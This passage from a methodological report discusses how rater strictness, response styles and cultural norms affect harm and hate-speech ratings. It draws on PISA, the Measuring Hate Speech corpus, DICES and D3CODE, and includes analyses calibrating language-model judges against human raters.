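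Model fit helps somewhat in choosing between the two kinds of model. Schoenmakers, Tijmstra and colleagues (2026), in *How Extreme Is It Anyways?*, fitted both to 1,457 PISA datasets, each containing one scale from one country in one year. Models with a style dimension always fit better than the model without one, and trees fit best in 80.5% of the datasets. But they fixed the average attitude at zero in every dataset, so the results show that students within a country differ in style but can't be used to check whether the correction gets the difference between two countries right.

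Using a nominal model, Lu and Bolt found that extreme responding mostly doesn't explain the PISA puzzle. The country-level correlation between enjoying science and doing well at it went from −0.44 without the style dimension to −0.39 with it, and the other six attitude scales changed even less. (The signs are reversed from the original, where a high score meant a negative attitude.) Extreme responding was almost unrelated to achievement between countries, so removing it could have little effect. Buckley had corrected for extreme responding in the same survey and found a large change, which is a good reason not to trust a single correction.

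The model changed the position of some countries. Before the correction, Thailand and Tunisia had nearly the same average for environmental responsibility. After it, the Thai average was about one within-country standard deviation more positive, because Thai students had tended to say "agree" where equally positive Tunisian students said "strongly agree".

### How standardizing erases a real difference

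Evaluators often prefer simpler methods than an item response model, such as centering the ratings (subtracting each person's or each country's average) or standardizing them (also dividing by the standard deviation). Both methods remove differences in strictness, but when populations rate different outputs, they also remove differences in how harmful those outputs are.

Suppose two populations use a five-point harm scale in exactly the same way. Each rates ten outputs in its own language, and the outputs in language B really are one point worse:

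| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4 | 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5 |
| Average rating | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| Average after standardizing | 0 | 0 |
| Share of 1s and 5s | 10% | 30% |

The two languages' sets of standardized ratings are identical, so the model appears equally safe in both. An output rated 4 gets a standardized score of 1.2 in language A and 0.2 in language B, although both populations mean the same thing by a 4.

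Standardizing in effect assumes that average harm is equal in both languages, which is right only if the whole gap comes from strictness. Dividing by the standard deviation also assumes that harm varies equally in both. In PISA, centering within countries would remove the puzzle, but only by giving every country, including Finland and Indonesia, the same average interest in mathematics.

Centering each rater's scores has the same effect if every rater sees only one language. It is much safer when bilingual raters judge comparable samples from both languages, because subtracting a rater's overall average doesn't change the difference between that rater's averages for the two languages.

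A style index computed from the harm ratings fails in a similar way. In the table, group B chose an end of the scale three times as often as group A, solely because its outputs were worse. A line through the two group averages has a slope of 5 points per unit of the index, so correcting for the 0.2 difference in the index removes the entire one-point gap, even though the gap is real. Estimating the slope from individual raters doesn't solve the problem, because raters who happen to get worse outputs give both more 5s and higher averages. With a slope of 3, for example, the correction would still remove 0.6 points of the real difference.

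The index should come from items unrelated to harm that both populations rate. Raters might judge how loud a recording is, how difficult a puzzle looks or how formal a letter sounds. If both groups choose the ends of the scale for 25% of these items, they have the same index and the one-point gap remains. The items need to be varied so that a real difference on one topic, such as a culture's idea of formality, has little influence on the index.

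He and Van de Vijver built their index from 15 items outside the teacher support scale. The average correlation between the items was only 0.15, which suggests that they didn't all measure one attitude. But they all concerned learning and teaching, so a student who loves school might strongly agree with many of them and look like an extreme responder. The index also had a reliability of only 0.57 to 0.69, and regressing on a noisy index usually removes too little of the response style. A harm test could use more items on less closely related topics, but its designers would still have to assume that people have the same response style when rating insults as when rating puzzles.

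### Stretch and shift

Even a good style index can correct only certain differences. Extreme responding stretches ratings away from the middle of the scale, and midpoint responding compresses them toward it. Suppose the average harm is 2.0 in both languages, but group B's ratings fall 1.5 times as far from the midpoint of 3. Ignoring the limits of the scale, group B's average rating will be 3 + 1.5 × (2.0 − 3) = 1.5. An analyst who has estimated the factor of 1.5 from unrelated items can reverse the calculation and recover 2.0.

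Suppose instead that group B rates every output half a point higher, without stretching the scale. Its ratings of puzzles and recordings may not show this shift, because a person can be strict about insults without finding puzzles difficult. Correcting the shift requires a link between the groups.

Acquiescence is also a shift, but it leaves a trace that strictness does not. *Accounting for response styles in rating data using IRT and IRTree models*, a tutorial on these methods, explains that measuring it requires reversed items. For harm, raters could say how far they agree, from 1 to 5, that "this answer is harmful" and that "this answer is safe". Reversing the second rating (subtracting it from 6) puts both on the same footing. Take an output that a neutral rater would give a 3.5 and a 2.5:

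| Rater | "Harmful" | "Safe" | "Safe" reversed | Average harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 3.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Agrees too readily | 4.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Strict | 4.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

The tendency to agree cancels out, while the strictness remains in full.

A common statistical check can miss the same problem. Researchers often accept a comparison of country averages if a scale passes a test of scalar invariance, meaning that its items have the same loadings and intercepts in every country. In the nine-country study, teacher support failed this test with the raw answers and passed after the correction for extreme responding. The correction had made the items more consistent with one another, but if everyone in a country rated all four items half a point higher, the model could treat this as a real difference in teacher support, and the scale could still pass.

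### When the style is part of the answer

Some researchers object to any correction for response style. He and Van de Vijver acknowledge that response style may be an integral part of a person's psychology and, averaged over a population, of a national culture. People may call an insult "extremely harmful" because insults hurt them more. A correction that moves their answers toward the middle would then discard part of what the evaluator wanted to measure.

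The objection is strongest against an index built from the harm ratings themselves. A community in which insults do more damage will use the top category often, and with such an index this would be counted as a response habit. An index built from unrelated items largely avoids the problem, since people who are badly hurt by insults have no particular reason to rate a recording as extremely loud. It would still adjust the ratings of people who feel strongly about everything. Whether that adjustment is appropriate depends on the purpose of the evaluation, as it does with differences in norms.

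He and Van de Vijver advise comparing scores with and without corrections. In their data, Spanish students reported clearly less teacher support than students in the other eight countries, but correcting for extreme responding removed most of that difference. They find the corrected result more plausible because they know of no research showing that Spanish teachers are so much less supportive. If a correction similarly shrinks a gap in harm ratings, the evaluator should publish both figures and have both populations rate some of the same outputs before deciding which figure to believe.

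## The Measuring Hate Speech corpus: estimating each rater's strictness

Shared items can link thousands of raters even when each person rates only a few. To build the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and elsewhere had 11,143 people rate 50,070 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit. They recruited the raters in the United States through the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk and chose comments written mainly in English (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022, *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus*). With raters from only one country, the corpus can't be used to compare national populations, but it does show how far a good design can separate a rater's strictness from a comment's hatefulness.

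Raters answered ten questions about each comment instead of only deciding whether it was hate speech. They judged, for example, how negative it was, whether it insulted or dehumanized a group, and whether it called for violence or genocide. Most questions had five possible answers, ranging, for example, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The researchers coded all the answers so that a higher number means a more hateful comment.

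### How shared comments connect the raters

In *Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning*, Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020) assigned comments to raters by first using machine learning to predict how hateful each comment was, then forming groups of four that covered the range of predictions. They put each group into four randomly chosen batches, so about four people rated each comment. Each batch contained five groups and six reference comments, for a total of 26 comments. A rater could share comments with up to 15 others through the groups alone.

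The reference comments connect the raters more directly. The researchers picked 70 comments to illustrate the levels of their scale, from support for a group to calls for genocide. Every batch included one from each of six levels, and each reference comment has more than 200 ratings.

Kennedy and colleagues then checked that all the raters and comments formed a single network. Each step in the network goes from a rater to a comment they rated, or from a comment to one of its raters. Any two points are at most six steps apart, and 3.6 on average. Short paths are useful because every step adds error. Every rater also saw both mild and extreme comments, unlike the V-Dem experts who gave a peaceful country the top rating every year.

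A multilingual test could not use the random groups of four, so only reference outputs or bridge raters could link the languages.

### The model, term by term

To estimate strictness, Kennedy and colleagues fitted a many-facet Rasch model. This is an item response model in which each influence on a rating, called a facet, adds to or subtracts from a common scale. For comment n, rater j, question i and answer category k,

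log(probability of category k / probability of category k − 1) = h(n) + s(j) − d(i) − t(i, k).

- h(n) is the latent hatefulness of the comment.
- s(j) is the rater's strictness.
- d(i) is the difficulty of the question, meaning how hateful a comment must be before raters tend to give the higher answers.
- t(i, k) is the extra difficulty of moving up to category k from the category below it on that question.

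The papers on the corpus subtract the rater's term and call it "severity", so a rater with high severity is less likely to call a comment hateful. In this report, strictness is severity with the sign reversed.

The scale is in logarithms of odds, so exponentiating a rater's strictness turns it into an odds ratio. A rater with a strictness of 0.5 has e^0.5 = 1.65 times the odds of a rater at zero of choosing "agree" over "neither", and also of choosing "strongly agree" over "agree". Suppose both are asked whether the same comment is insulting:

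| Strictness | Strongly disagree | Disagree | Neither | Agree | Strongly agree | Average (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 20.0% | 40.0% | 20.0% | 10.0% | 3.0 |
| 0.5 | 3.2% | 10.5% | 34.5% | 28.4% | 23.4% | 3.6 |

The model therefore estimates the same hatefulness for a comment that averages 3.6 among the stricter raters as for one that averages 3.0 among raters whose strictness is zero.

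Each rater answered up to 260 questions, so the estimates of strictness are fairly precise. Kennedy and colleagues report a reliability of 0.94, so about 94% of the variation in estimated strictness reflects differences between raters and the rest is estimation error. The true figure is probably lower, because the model assumes that a rater's ten answers about a comment are independent after accounting for hatefulness, difficulty and strictness. A rater who misreads a joke as an insult will probably also call it disrespectful and humiliating.

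The model is also simpler than V-Dem's, which gives every expert separate thresholds. Here one number shifts all of a rater's answers in the same direction on every question and comment. The model therefore can't accurately describe a rater who favors both ends of the scale or who is strict only about some topics.

### Checking the questions, the answers and the raters

The difficulties provide a first check, because questions about worse content should be harder. The table lists the difficulty estimates from the 2020 analysis and the number of answer categories before and after the researchers merged some of them.

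| Question | Difficulty | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | −2.62 | 5, all kept |
| Respect | −2.26 | 5, all kept |
| Attacks or defends the group | −1.10 | 5 merged into 4 |
| Insult | −0.94 | 5 merged into 4 |
| Calls the group inferior or superior | −0.51 | 5 merged into 2 |
| Dehumanizes | 0.61 | 5 merged into 2 |
| Humiliates | 0.63 | 5 merged into 3 |
| Is hate speech | 0.86 | 3 merged into 2 |
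| Calls for violence | 2.22 | 5 merged into 2 |
| Calls for genocide | 3.11 | 5 merged into 2 |

The researchers expected this order. The average scores of the reference comments rose from level to level, but comments meant to illustrate hostility scored close to those meant to illustrate dehumanization, and calls for violence scored close to calls for genocide.

Fit statistics compare the answers with the model's predictions. A mean-square statistic of 1 means the answers are as random as the model predicts. Higher values mean they are more random, and lower values mean they are too predictable. All ten questions had values between 0.85 and 1.19, within the usual target of 0.7 to 1.3.

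The same statistic can identify careless raters without flagging strict ones. Someone who consistently gives higher answers than others can fit perfectly, but someone who clicks at random won't. Kennedy and colleagues excluded raters whose values were above 1.9 or below 0.37, as well as those who saw an identity group mentioned in fewer than 20% of their comments. These rules removed 24% of the raters. Other filters, including one for extreme strictness, brought the total excluded to 31.6%.

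In a cross-cultural test, such filters could remove real differences between populations along with careless raters. If raters in one country don't recognize that a comment refers to a local minority, or are all much stricter than raters elsewhere, the filters will exclude more of them. An evaluator should therefore report how many raters the filters remove from each population, and repeat the comparison without the strictness filter.

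Another check is whether t(i, k) increases with each answer category, as it should on a well-functioning scale. Each answer is then the most likely one at some level of hatefulness. If moving from "neither" to "agree" is harder than moving from "agree" to "strongly agree", then "agree" is never the most likely answer. The usual remedy is to merge categories. The researchers did this for eight of the ten questions, including the one about calls for genocide, where many raters evidently couldn't distinguish five degrees.

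Strict and lenient raters should give different answers to the same comment. The model corrects for this as long as each rater is consistent, so raters don't have to agree. Sachdeva and colleagues found that Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was below 0.5 for every question before the merging.

### Strictness that changes with the target

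A rater can be strict about comments on one group and lenient about comments on another. Psychometricians call this differential rater functioning, the rater equivalent of DIF. In *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022) looked for it in the corpus. The raters had reported their own race, religion, politics and other traits, and had marked which groups each comment was about.

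Two of the reference comments illustrate the pattern. Black raters found an insult aimed at a Black person more disrespectful, humiliating and hateful than white raters did, but the two groups agreed about how violent it was. Women found a comment about female comedians more insulting than men did, but both groups mostly agreed that it was not hate speech, so a single yes-or-no question about hate speech would not have shown the difference.

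To test for a general pattern, the researchers fitted one model to ratings of comments about Black people and another to ratings of comments about white people, holding the difficulties fixed. They compared each rater's strictness in the two models. The median Black rater was 0.35 stricter about comments on Black people than about those on white people, which multiplies the odds of a higher answer by 1.42. For the median white rater, the difference was −0.03, an odds ratio of 0.97. The difference also varied with the raters' politics, religion, gender and sexual orientation, but not significantly with their income or education.

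These are differences between medians, and individual raters in both groups varied widely. Much of that variation is probably noise, because the 4,276 raters in this comparison each judged an average of at most about six comments on the two groups combined. When the researchers instead gave each rater a separate adjustment for each target group, most of the adjustments were not statistically significant.

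A third analysis covered eight racial categories and estimated an adjustment for every pairing of rater group and target group. Most groups rated comments about themselves as more hateful than the model otherwise predicted. The effect was significant for white, Black, Asian and Middle Eastern raters, but not for Latino raters, even though the analysis included many of them.

All these adjustments are relative to the whole pool of raters, more than 80% of whom were white. The pool's average is therefore close to the white raters' average, which makes the gap between Black and white raters look like a peculiarity of the Black raters, although it is a finding about both groups. If the pool were mostly Black, the same ratings would make white raters look unusually lenient about insults to Black people.

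### Language models on the human scale

Researchers can also use the corpus to calibrate an LLM judge. In *Rating the Raters* (August 2026), Sachdeva and Boudol gave the 70 reference comments and the ten questions to nine language models. They fixed the comments' hatefulness and the questions' difficulty at the values estimated from human ratings, then estimated how strict each model was. The table reverses the signs of their "severity" values, so a higher number means the model flags comments more readily.

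| Model | Strictness | Odds of a higher answer, compared with a rater at zero |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.18 | 1.20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.26 | 1.30 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0.40 | 1.49 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.43 | 1.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.49 | 1.63 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.54 | 1.72 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.71 | 2.03 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.76 | 2.14 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.27 | 3.56 |

All nine models were stricter than the median human rater. In a larger set of 33 models, those that scored higher on an index of general capability tended to be less strict (the correlation between the index and leniency was 0.52).

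A single strictness score per model hides differences between questions. Given their overall strictness, all nine models were more likely than expected to call a comment hate speech, but generally less likely to say that it dehumanized people or called for violence or genocide. For example, one comment swore at an immigrant and told them to learn the language. About 65% of human raters called it dehumanizing, but only two of the nine models did. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that models read the questions about extreme content more literally. The models would therefore look stricter on a test with only the question "Is this hate speech?" than on one about violence.

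The order of the questions also affected the models' strictness. When the researchers put genocide first and sentiment last, four models became significantly more lenient. For GPT-OSS 120B, the odds changed by a factor of 1.84, which lowers its strictness from 0.76 to about 0.15, below GPT-5.4's in the original order. Strictness therefore depends partly on the prompt, so an evaluator who uses a language model to link languages should keep the questions in the same order in every language.

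The models' strictness also depended on the group a comment was about. In a test on 5,990 comments about 14 groups, 82 of the 126 combinations of model and group showed a significant shift. All nine models flagged comments about Muslims more readily than expected, and they generally flagged comments about gay people less readily than expected. The expectation comes from the American raters, 42% of whom were Christian, so the shift for Muslims could mean that the models are especially strict about such comments or that the raters were especially lenient. As with the judge and the annotators in the ten-language test, the comparison shows only that the two differ.

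The models agreed with one another more than people did on nine of the ten questions. For example, Krippendorff's alpha for whether a reference comment called for violence was 0.76 for the models and 0.70 for people. But when Sachdeva and Boudol fitted a scale to the models' original five-category answers, the categories for violence, genocide and dehumanization were out of order. Models that mostly choose "strongly disagree" or "strongly agree" could produce both results, because they can agree closely while hardly using the categories in between. Averaging such answers would treat the step from "disagree" to "neither" as meaningful, although the models barely make that distinction.

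### Rankings of AI summaries before and after correction

Few evaluations of AI outputs correct for rater strictness. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) applies such a correction in a reanalysis of ratings collected by OpenAI. The ratings covered news summaries by 17 versions of language models, human-written summaries, and the first three sentences of each article. Fifteen raters scored the summaries from 1 to 7 for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. In this study, a rater with high severity gives low scores for quality.

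T5 had the best raw average, followed by a model trained on human-written news summaries and then one trained with human feedback. After the correction, two models trained with human feedback ranked highest, ahead of T5 and even the human-written summaries. The weakest models stayed near the bottom.

Only part of this change comes from the correction for raters. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish also fitted a statistical model with a latent quality scale but no rater terms, and this was enough to move the third-placed model into second place. Most raters who scored an article scored all 19 of its summaries, so a rater who was equally strict about everything would have lowered all the averages about equally. This makes a large change in ranking surprising.

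The way they fitted the model may explain some of it. They analyzed each source of summaries separately because they could not estimate a joint model with a term for the source. A rater's strictness could differ from one source to the next, and each analysis had its own zero point. Comparing the corrected averages requires an assumption that links these scales, for example that the raters were on average equally strict about every source. If raters were harsher on one model's style, the correction could count a real preference as strictness, or the reverse. The researchers call their results a proof of concept. The study establishes that the choice of statistical model can change which system ranks first, but no independent measure of quality confirms the corrected ranking.

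### When a group is strict about one topic

These problems get worse when two populations have different norms. Suppose populations A and B rate the same comments, and B is slightly stricter about threats and ethnic insults but much stricter about religious insults. The first column of numbers shows the difference in strictness on the log-odds scale, and the other columns show what remains of it after three possible corrections.

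| Topic | B minus A | After subtracting the average, 0.6 | After subtracting 0.2, with threats and ethnic insults as anchors | After a separate correction for each topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Ethnic insults | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Religious insults | 1.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0 |

The basic Rasch model does roughly what the second column shows. It removes a single value per rater, so B looks lenient about threats even though its raters were stricter about them. The value also depends on the mix of comments. If half were religious insults, the average would be 0.8 instead of 0.6.

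An analyst can add an interaction between population and topic, as Sachdeva and colleagues did for raters and targets. The extended model detects that B treats religious insults differently, but it fits the ratings equally well whether the analyst calls that difference strictness or a norm. Whether to keep the difference therefore depends on the purpose of the evaluation. An evaluator who keeps it might use the anchors in the third column, if there is good reason to think the two populations see threats and ethnic insults alike.

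Sachdeva and colleagues describe the pattern they found as "sensitivity" rather than "bias", because hate speech has no agreed correct rating. They propose helping raters from the majority become as sensitive as raters from the targeted group, who have experience that the majority lacks. Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022), in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity*, likewise argue that raters who identify with the subject of a comment can give more nuanced ratings than randomly chosen raters.

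That is a reasonable view of what hate speech is, but it doesn't come from the Rasch model. White raters were also stricter about comments on their own group, and the model represents this with the same kind of term. Sachdeva and colleagues explicitly reject any such sensitivity that reinforces white supremacy. They have to rely on a view about history and power to accept one group's sensitivity and question another's.

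A norm that all the raters share is harder to detect, because it becomes part of the comments' scores. If Americans are generally relaxed about insults to a certain group, comments containing those insults will score as less hateful. Kennedy and colleagues expect that extending the scale even to other English-speaking countries will require a broader theory of hate speech, because cultures and vulnerable groups differ.

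The questionnaire reflects American assumptions. Its list of identities follows US hate crime law and includes race, religion and disability but not caste. A rater in India who reads an insult about someone's caste might classify it under ethnicity or religion, or choose "none of the above". Choosing that option skips most of the remaining questions, so the model has few answers from which to estimate how hateful the insult was.

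## DICES and D3CODE: the same items rated in many countries

The Measuring Hate Speech corpus links raters within one country. Several other datasets use a crossed design, in which raters from different countries judge the same items. If Americans and Indians rate the same chatbot reply differently, the reply can't be the reason. For a single item, roughly,

rating gap = difference in strictness + difference in perceived harm.

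The second term covers both norms and real differences in local damage. A crossed design therefore removes the model's behavior, one of the four possible sources of a gap, and leaves the other three. It can't show whether a model behaves worse in Hindi than in English, but it gives an idea of how much of such a gap the raters alone could produce.

### Chatbot conversations rated in the United States and India

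DICES (Diversity in Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety) consists of conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) reports that 93 raters in India and 80 in the United States judged 990 conversations on 24 safety questions. Each conversation received 60 to 70 sets of answers. A second part has 350 conversations, which only Americans rated. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) adds that the 990 conversations were rated in two phases, each with raters from both countries.

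The dataset counts a rater as judging a conversation unsafe if they answer "yes" to at least one safety question. This rule magnifies small differences in strictness. A rater with an independent 1% chance of answering "yes" to each of 24 questions will judge 21% of conversations unsafe. With a 2% chance per question, they will judge 38% unsafe.

Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2023), in *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data*, measured how far apart two raters' answers were, with 0 meaning identical answers. The average distance was 0.030 between two Americans and 0.064 between two Indians. Consistency also varied between the two pools from which raters were recruited. Indians from the first pool (0.045) were about as consistent with one another as Americans from the second (0.043). The difference between the pools was not statistically significant, but an evaluator who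 recruits each country through a different platform could still mistake a platform effect for a national one.

Nineteen people took part in both phases, which were four months apart. Eleven of them contradicted their earlier answers at least ten times, and one did so 3,199 times. Some of the disagreement between countries must therefore be noise.

These distances don't show which country is stricter. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, looked for conversations that a majority in only one population would call unsafe. They found 130, of which 107 were unsafe only to the Indian raters and 23 only to the Americans. Stricter Indian raters would explain the imbalance. The other 23 don't fit a difference in strictness alone, but chance could account for many of them. The method flags a conversation when the estimated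 probability of such a split exceeds 0.5, and a conversation that truly divides both populations evenly will be flagged about 31% of the time.

### Offensive comments in 21 countries

D3CODE covers many more countries than DICES, with fewer ratings per item. For *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) recruited 4,309 people in 21 countries, which they grouped into eight regions. Participants rated 4,554 English social media comments on a five-point scale from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive". Each person rated about 40 comments, and at least three people from every region rated each comment. The design is therefore crossed by region but not by country, so a given comment may have had a rater from Qatar and none from Egypt.

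*Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2023), by the same team, reports average ratings by region, with the lowest category scored as 0. The averages were highest in the Arab region (1.19) and Latin America (1.13), and lowest in Oceania and the "Sinosphere", which includes China (both 0.80). Of the 28 pairs of regions, 25 differed significantly. Yet region accounted for only 0.7% of the variance in the ratings and country for 2.9%, while differences between individuals accounted for 39.5%. If an evaluator uses three raters per language, the choice of individuals could easily create a larger gap between languages than the raters' nationality does.

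Regional averages also hide differences between countries in the same region. Participants in China averaged below 0.6, so others in the Sinosphere must have averaged above 0.8. Davani and colleagues suspect that the Chinese result partly reflects an unusual sample, since more than two thirds of the participants were between 30 and 50 years old.

Half the participants received a definition of "extremely offensive" that mentioned profanity and fighting words meant to insult a target. If regions differed only in how they understood the label, the definition should have eliminated the differences between their ratings. It reduced them somewhat, but they remained significant. But the definition covered only the top category, so participants could still disagree about which items were "not offensive at all".

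Participants could also answer that they didn't understand a comment. People in North America, Oceania and Western Europe chose this about 6% of the time, compared with 2% in Sub-Saharan Africa and the Sinosphere. People probably differed in how willing they were to admit confusion, since Americans and Australians are unlikely to have found English slang harder than Vietnamese participants did. Some participants who didn't understand a comment probably guessed instead. The analysis excludes the "don't understand" answers but keeps any guesses.

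Davani and colleagues argue that moral values explain part of the regional differences. Every participant filled out a questionnaire on six moral concerns, and two of them, care (avoiding harm to others) and purity, statistically accounted for some of the effect of region. People who scored one point above their country's average on care rated comments 0.14 higher. Because the questionnaire also uses a rating scale, someone who habitually picks high numbers would score high on care and rate comments as more offensive, whatever their values. But that habit should have affected all six concerns, and only two accounted for any of the regional effect.

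### Three patterns and what they suggest

The pattern of gaps across items gives more information than the average gap. Suppose groups A and B rate the same four outputs from 1 to 5, and group B's ratings follow one of three patterns:

| Output | Group A | B: uniform shift | B: changed order | B: gap on one topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb instructions | 4.0 | 4.5 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Wrong medicine dose | 3.0 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
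| Insult to a religion | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Mild swearing | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Average | 2.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |

The averages alone would be misleading, because group B has the same average in the first and third patterns, and the same average as group A in the second.

A uniform shift suggests that group B simply uses higher categories, although people in group B may really consider all four outputs more harmful.

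A change in the order of the outputs is stronger evidence of different norms or stakes. If both groups perceive the same harm, and each applies its own thresholds consistently to every output, the more harmful output will get the higher average in both groups. Neither strictness nor a preference for the ends of the scale can reverse that order. A reversal that persists with many raters must have another cause, though it could be a word that one group misunderstood.

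A rating gap that appears on only one topic also suggests that the groups differ in norms or stakes, but the limits of the scale can produce the same pattern. If group B rates everything one category higher, outputs that group A already rates 5, the top of the scale, will show no gap, and the difference will seem limited to milder topics. Yes-or-no labels make this worse because a uniform shift then changes only the labels of items near the cutoff.

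D3CODE has signs of the second and third patterns. Regions disagreed more about comments that mention a religion, gender or sexual orientation than about other comments. Different norms are a natural explanation, but these comments may also have been closer to the line between offensive and inoffensive. Some judgments also appeared to reverse between regions. Most raters in the Arab region, but not in Oceania, found it offensive to ask whether public support for adultery or abortion changes God's law. Most raters in Oceania, but not in the Arab region, found a taunt about a Christian "child predator" offensive. A difference in thresholds can't produce both results. But each majority may consist of only three people, and Davani and colleagues picked these examples from the most disputed of 4,554 comments, where chance would produce some reversals.

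A 2021 survey by Jiang and colleagues has far more ratings per item. About 1,400 people in Brazil, Egypt, India, Indonesia, the Philippines, Turkey, the United States and Vietnam rated how upsetting 66 harmful topics were, with an average of 742 ratings per topic. When Saakyan and colleagues reanalyzed the survey, countries' cultural backgrounds predicted people's ratings, but there were only two topics that a majority in just one cultural group rated "very upsetting" or worse. This looks more like a general shift in ratings between groups than a conflict over norms. However, broad topics may hide disagreement, since people can be equally upset by hate speech and still disagree about which posts are hate speech.

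In six of the eight datasets in the same reanalysis, a country's cultural zone helped predict ratings even after accounting for the raters' age, gender and, where available, ethnicity. Saakyan and colleagues treat this as evidence that cultural values matter for safety ratings. But their main model adds one constant per zone, a uniform shift that stricter use of the scale would also produce.

### Ableist comments in India and the United States

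The clearest reversals come from a smaller study. Phutane and Vashistha (2025), in *Disability Across Cultures*, asked 130 disabled people in the United States and 45 in India to rate social media comments for ableism, meaning prejudice against disabled people, from 0 to 10. On average, the Indian participants rated the 85 ableist comments slightly higher, at 6.97 against 6.47. Individual comments tell a different story:

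| Comment | India | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Calls all disabled people defective | 9.56 | 9.11 |
| Asks if the person's partner really loves them | 8.13 | 0.67 |
| Calls someone with ADHD a superhero | 2.40 | 6.89 |
| Praises the person for being so positive | 1.63 | 5.28 |

An analyst who attributed the average gap to strictness would subtract 0.5 from the Indian ratings. This would widen the gap on the last comment from 3.65 to 4.15.

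The participants also explained their ratings. Many Indian participants thought the praise was meant to encourage, while the Americans found it condescending. The Americans considered the question about the partner rude but not ableist, since anyone could be asked it. These explanations are evidence about norms that no statistical model could extract from the ratings alone.

The study is too small to estimate how common such reversals are. Each comment had only three to five ratings per group, so noise alone could have substantially lowered the correlation between the two countries' rankings, which was 0.55 for ableism. If each country's averages had a reliability of 0.6, two countries with identical views would show a correlation of about 0.6. Still, gaps of four to seven points, with matching explanations, are hard to attribute to chance.

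Phutane and Vashistha also gave language models the same comments in English and Hindi, a test that the ten-language exercise lacked. The four American models generally rated the Hindi versions as less harmful. For example, their average toxicity rating for "What is wrong with you?" fell from 8.3 in English to 3.2 in Hindi. Indian participants' ratings did not differ significantly between the languages. An evaluator who used one of these models to rate both languages would probably have underestimated harm in Hindi.

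### Measuring responsiveness without a common scale

In *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) ask whether a group gives higher scores to more severe content, which avoids the question of whether one group's 3 equals another group's 3. This requires a reference that labels each item safe or unsafe. The labels can come from trained raters who follow guidelines, or from all the crowd raters outside the group being studied.

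Their first measure, monotonic precision area, checks whether each step up the scale means something:

1. For each score, find its precision, which is the share of items with that score that the reference calls unsafe.
2. Compare the score with every lower score in turn. Each time, subtract the highest precision reached up to that lower score, and then add up the differences.
3. Add the results for all scores and divide by the largest possible total. A negative result counts as 0.

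The second measure, weighted recall area, measures how well the scores separate safe from unsafe items. It is the chance that a random unsafe item scores strictly higher than a random safe one. The calculation multiplies, for each score, the share of safe items that got a lower score by the share of unsafe items that got exactly that score, then adds up the products.

Suppose two raters judge the same 100 items, 40 of them unsafe, on a scale from 0 to 2:

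| Score | Rater 1: items (unsafe) | Precision | Rater 2: items (unsafe) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 (5) | 10% | 70 (15) | 21% |
| 1 | 20 (10) | 50% | 30 (25) | 83% |
| 2 | 30 (25) | 83% | 0 | none |

For rater 1, score 1 contributes 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40 to the monotonic precision area, and score 2 contributes (0.83 − 0.10) + (0.83 − 0.50), or about 1.07. These add up to 1.47 out of a maximum of 2 on this scale, so the area is 1.47 / 2 = 0.73. The weighted recall area is (45/60 × 10/40) + (55/60 × 25/40) = 0.76.

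Rater 2 gets only 0.31 and 0.57 on the two measures, but differs from rater 1 only in being more lenient, giving a 0 where rater 1 gives a 1 and a 1 where rater 1 gives a 2. In simulations by Mishra and colleagues, lowering some of the scores hardly affected the first measure but reduced the second. Both measures fall when a shift empties the top category, as it does here. A low value can therefore reflect how a rater uses the scale as well as a different view of severity.

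Mishra and colleagues applied the measures to ratings of AI-generated images by people of different ethnicities, ages and genders, so the results don't compare countries. With trained raters as the reference, Latino and East Asian groups had the lowest monotonic precision area, although they separated safe from unsafe images about as well as everyone else. With the rest of the crowd as the reference, Black groups were lowest on both measures. The change suggests that a low value depends as much on the reference as on the group. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the crowd as a whole misses harms that Black raters notice and the guidelines cover. In a second dataset, of toxicity ratings, monotonic precision area was lower for groups who considered religion important and for LGBTQ+ groups.

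They reject a common scale on principle. An item response model would place all raters on one severity scale and, in their words, reduce "pluralistic variations to misfit or residual error". Their alternative can't produce a corrected gap between two groups. It also still assumes a shared underlying severity that moves everyone's judgment in the same direction, which is hard to reconcile with comments that Indians and Americans rank in opposite orders.

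### Signal or error

The disagreement over a common scale reflects a wider dispute. Pluralists want AI systems to accommodate different values, and perspectivists want datasets to preserve each rater's view instead of merging them into one correct label. Aroyo and colleagues chose the word "diversity" over "bias" because differences between populations may matter for how well a model works in practice. Davani and colleagues object that item response models, including the one used for the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, combine people's differing views into a single construct.

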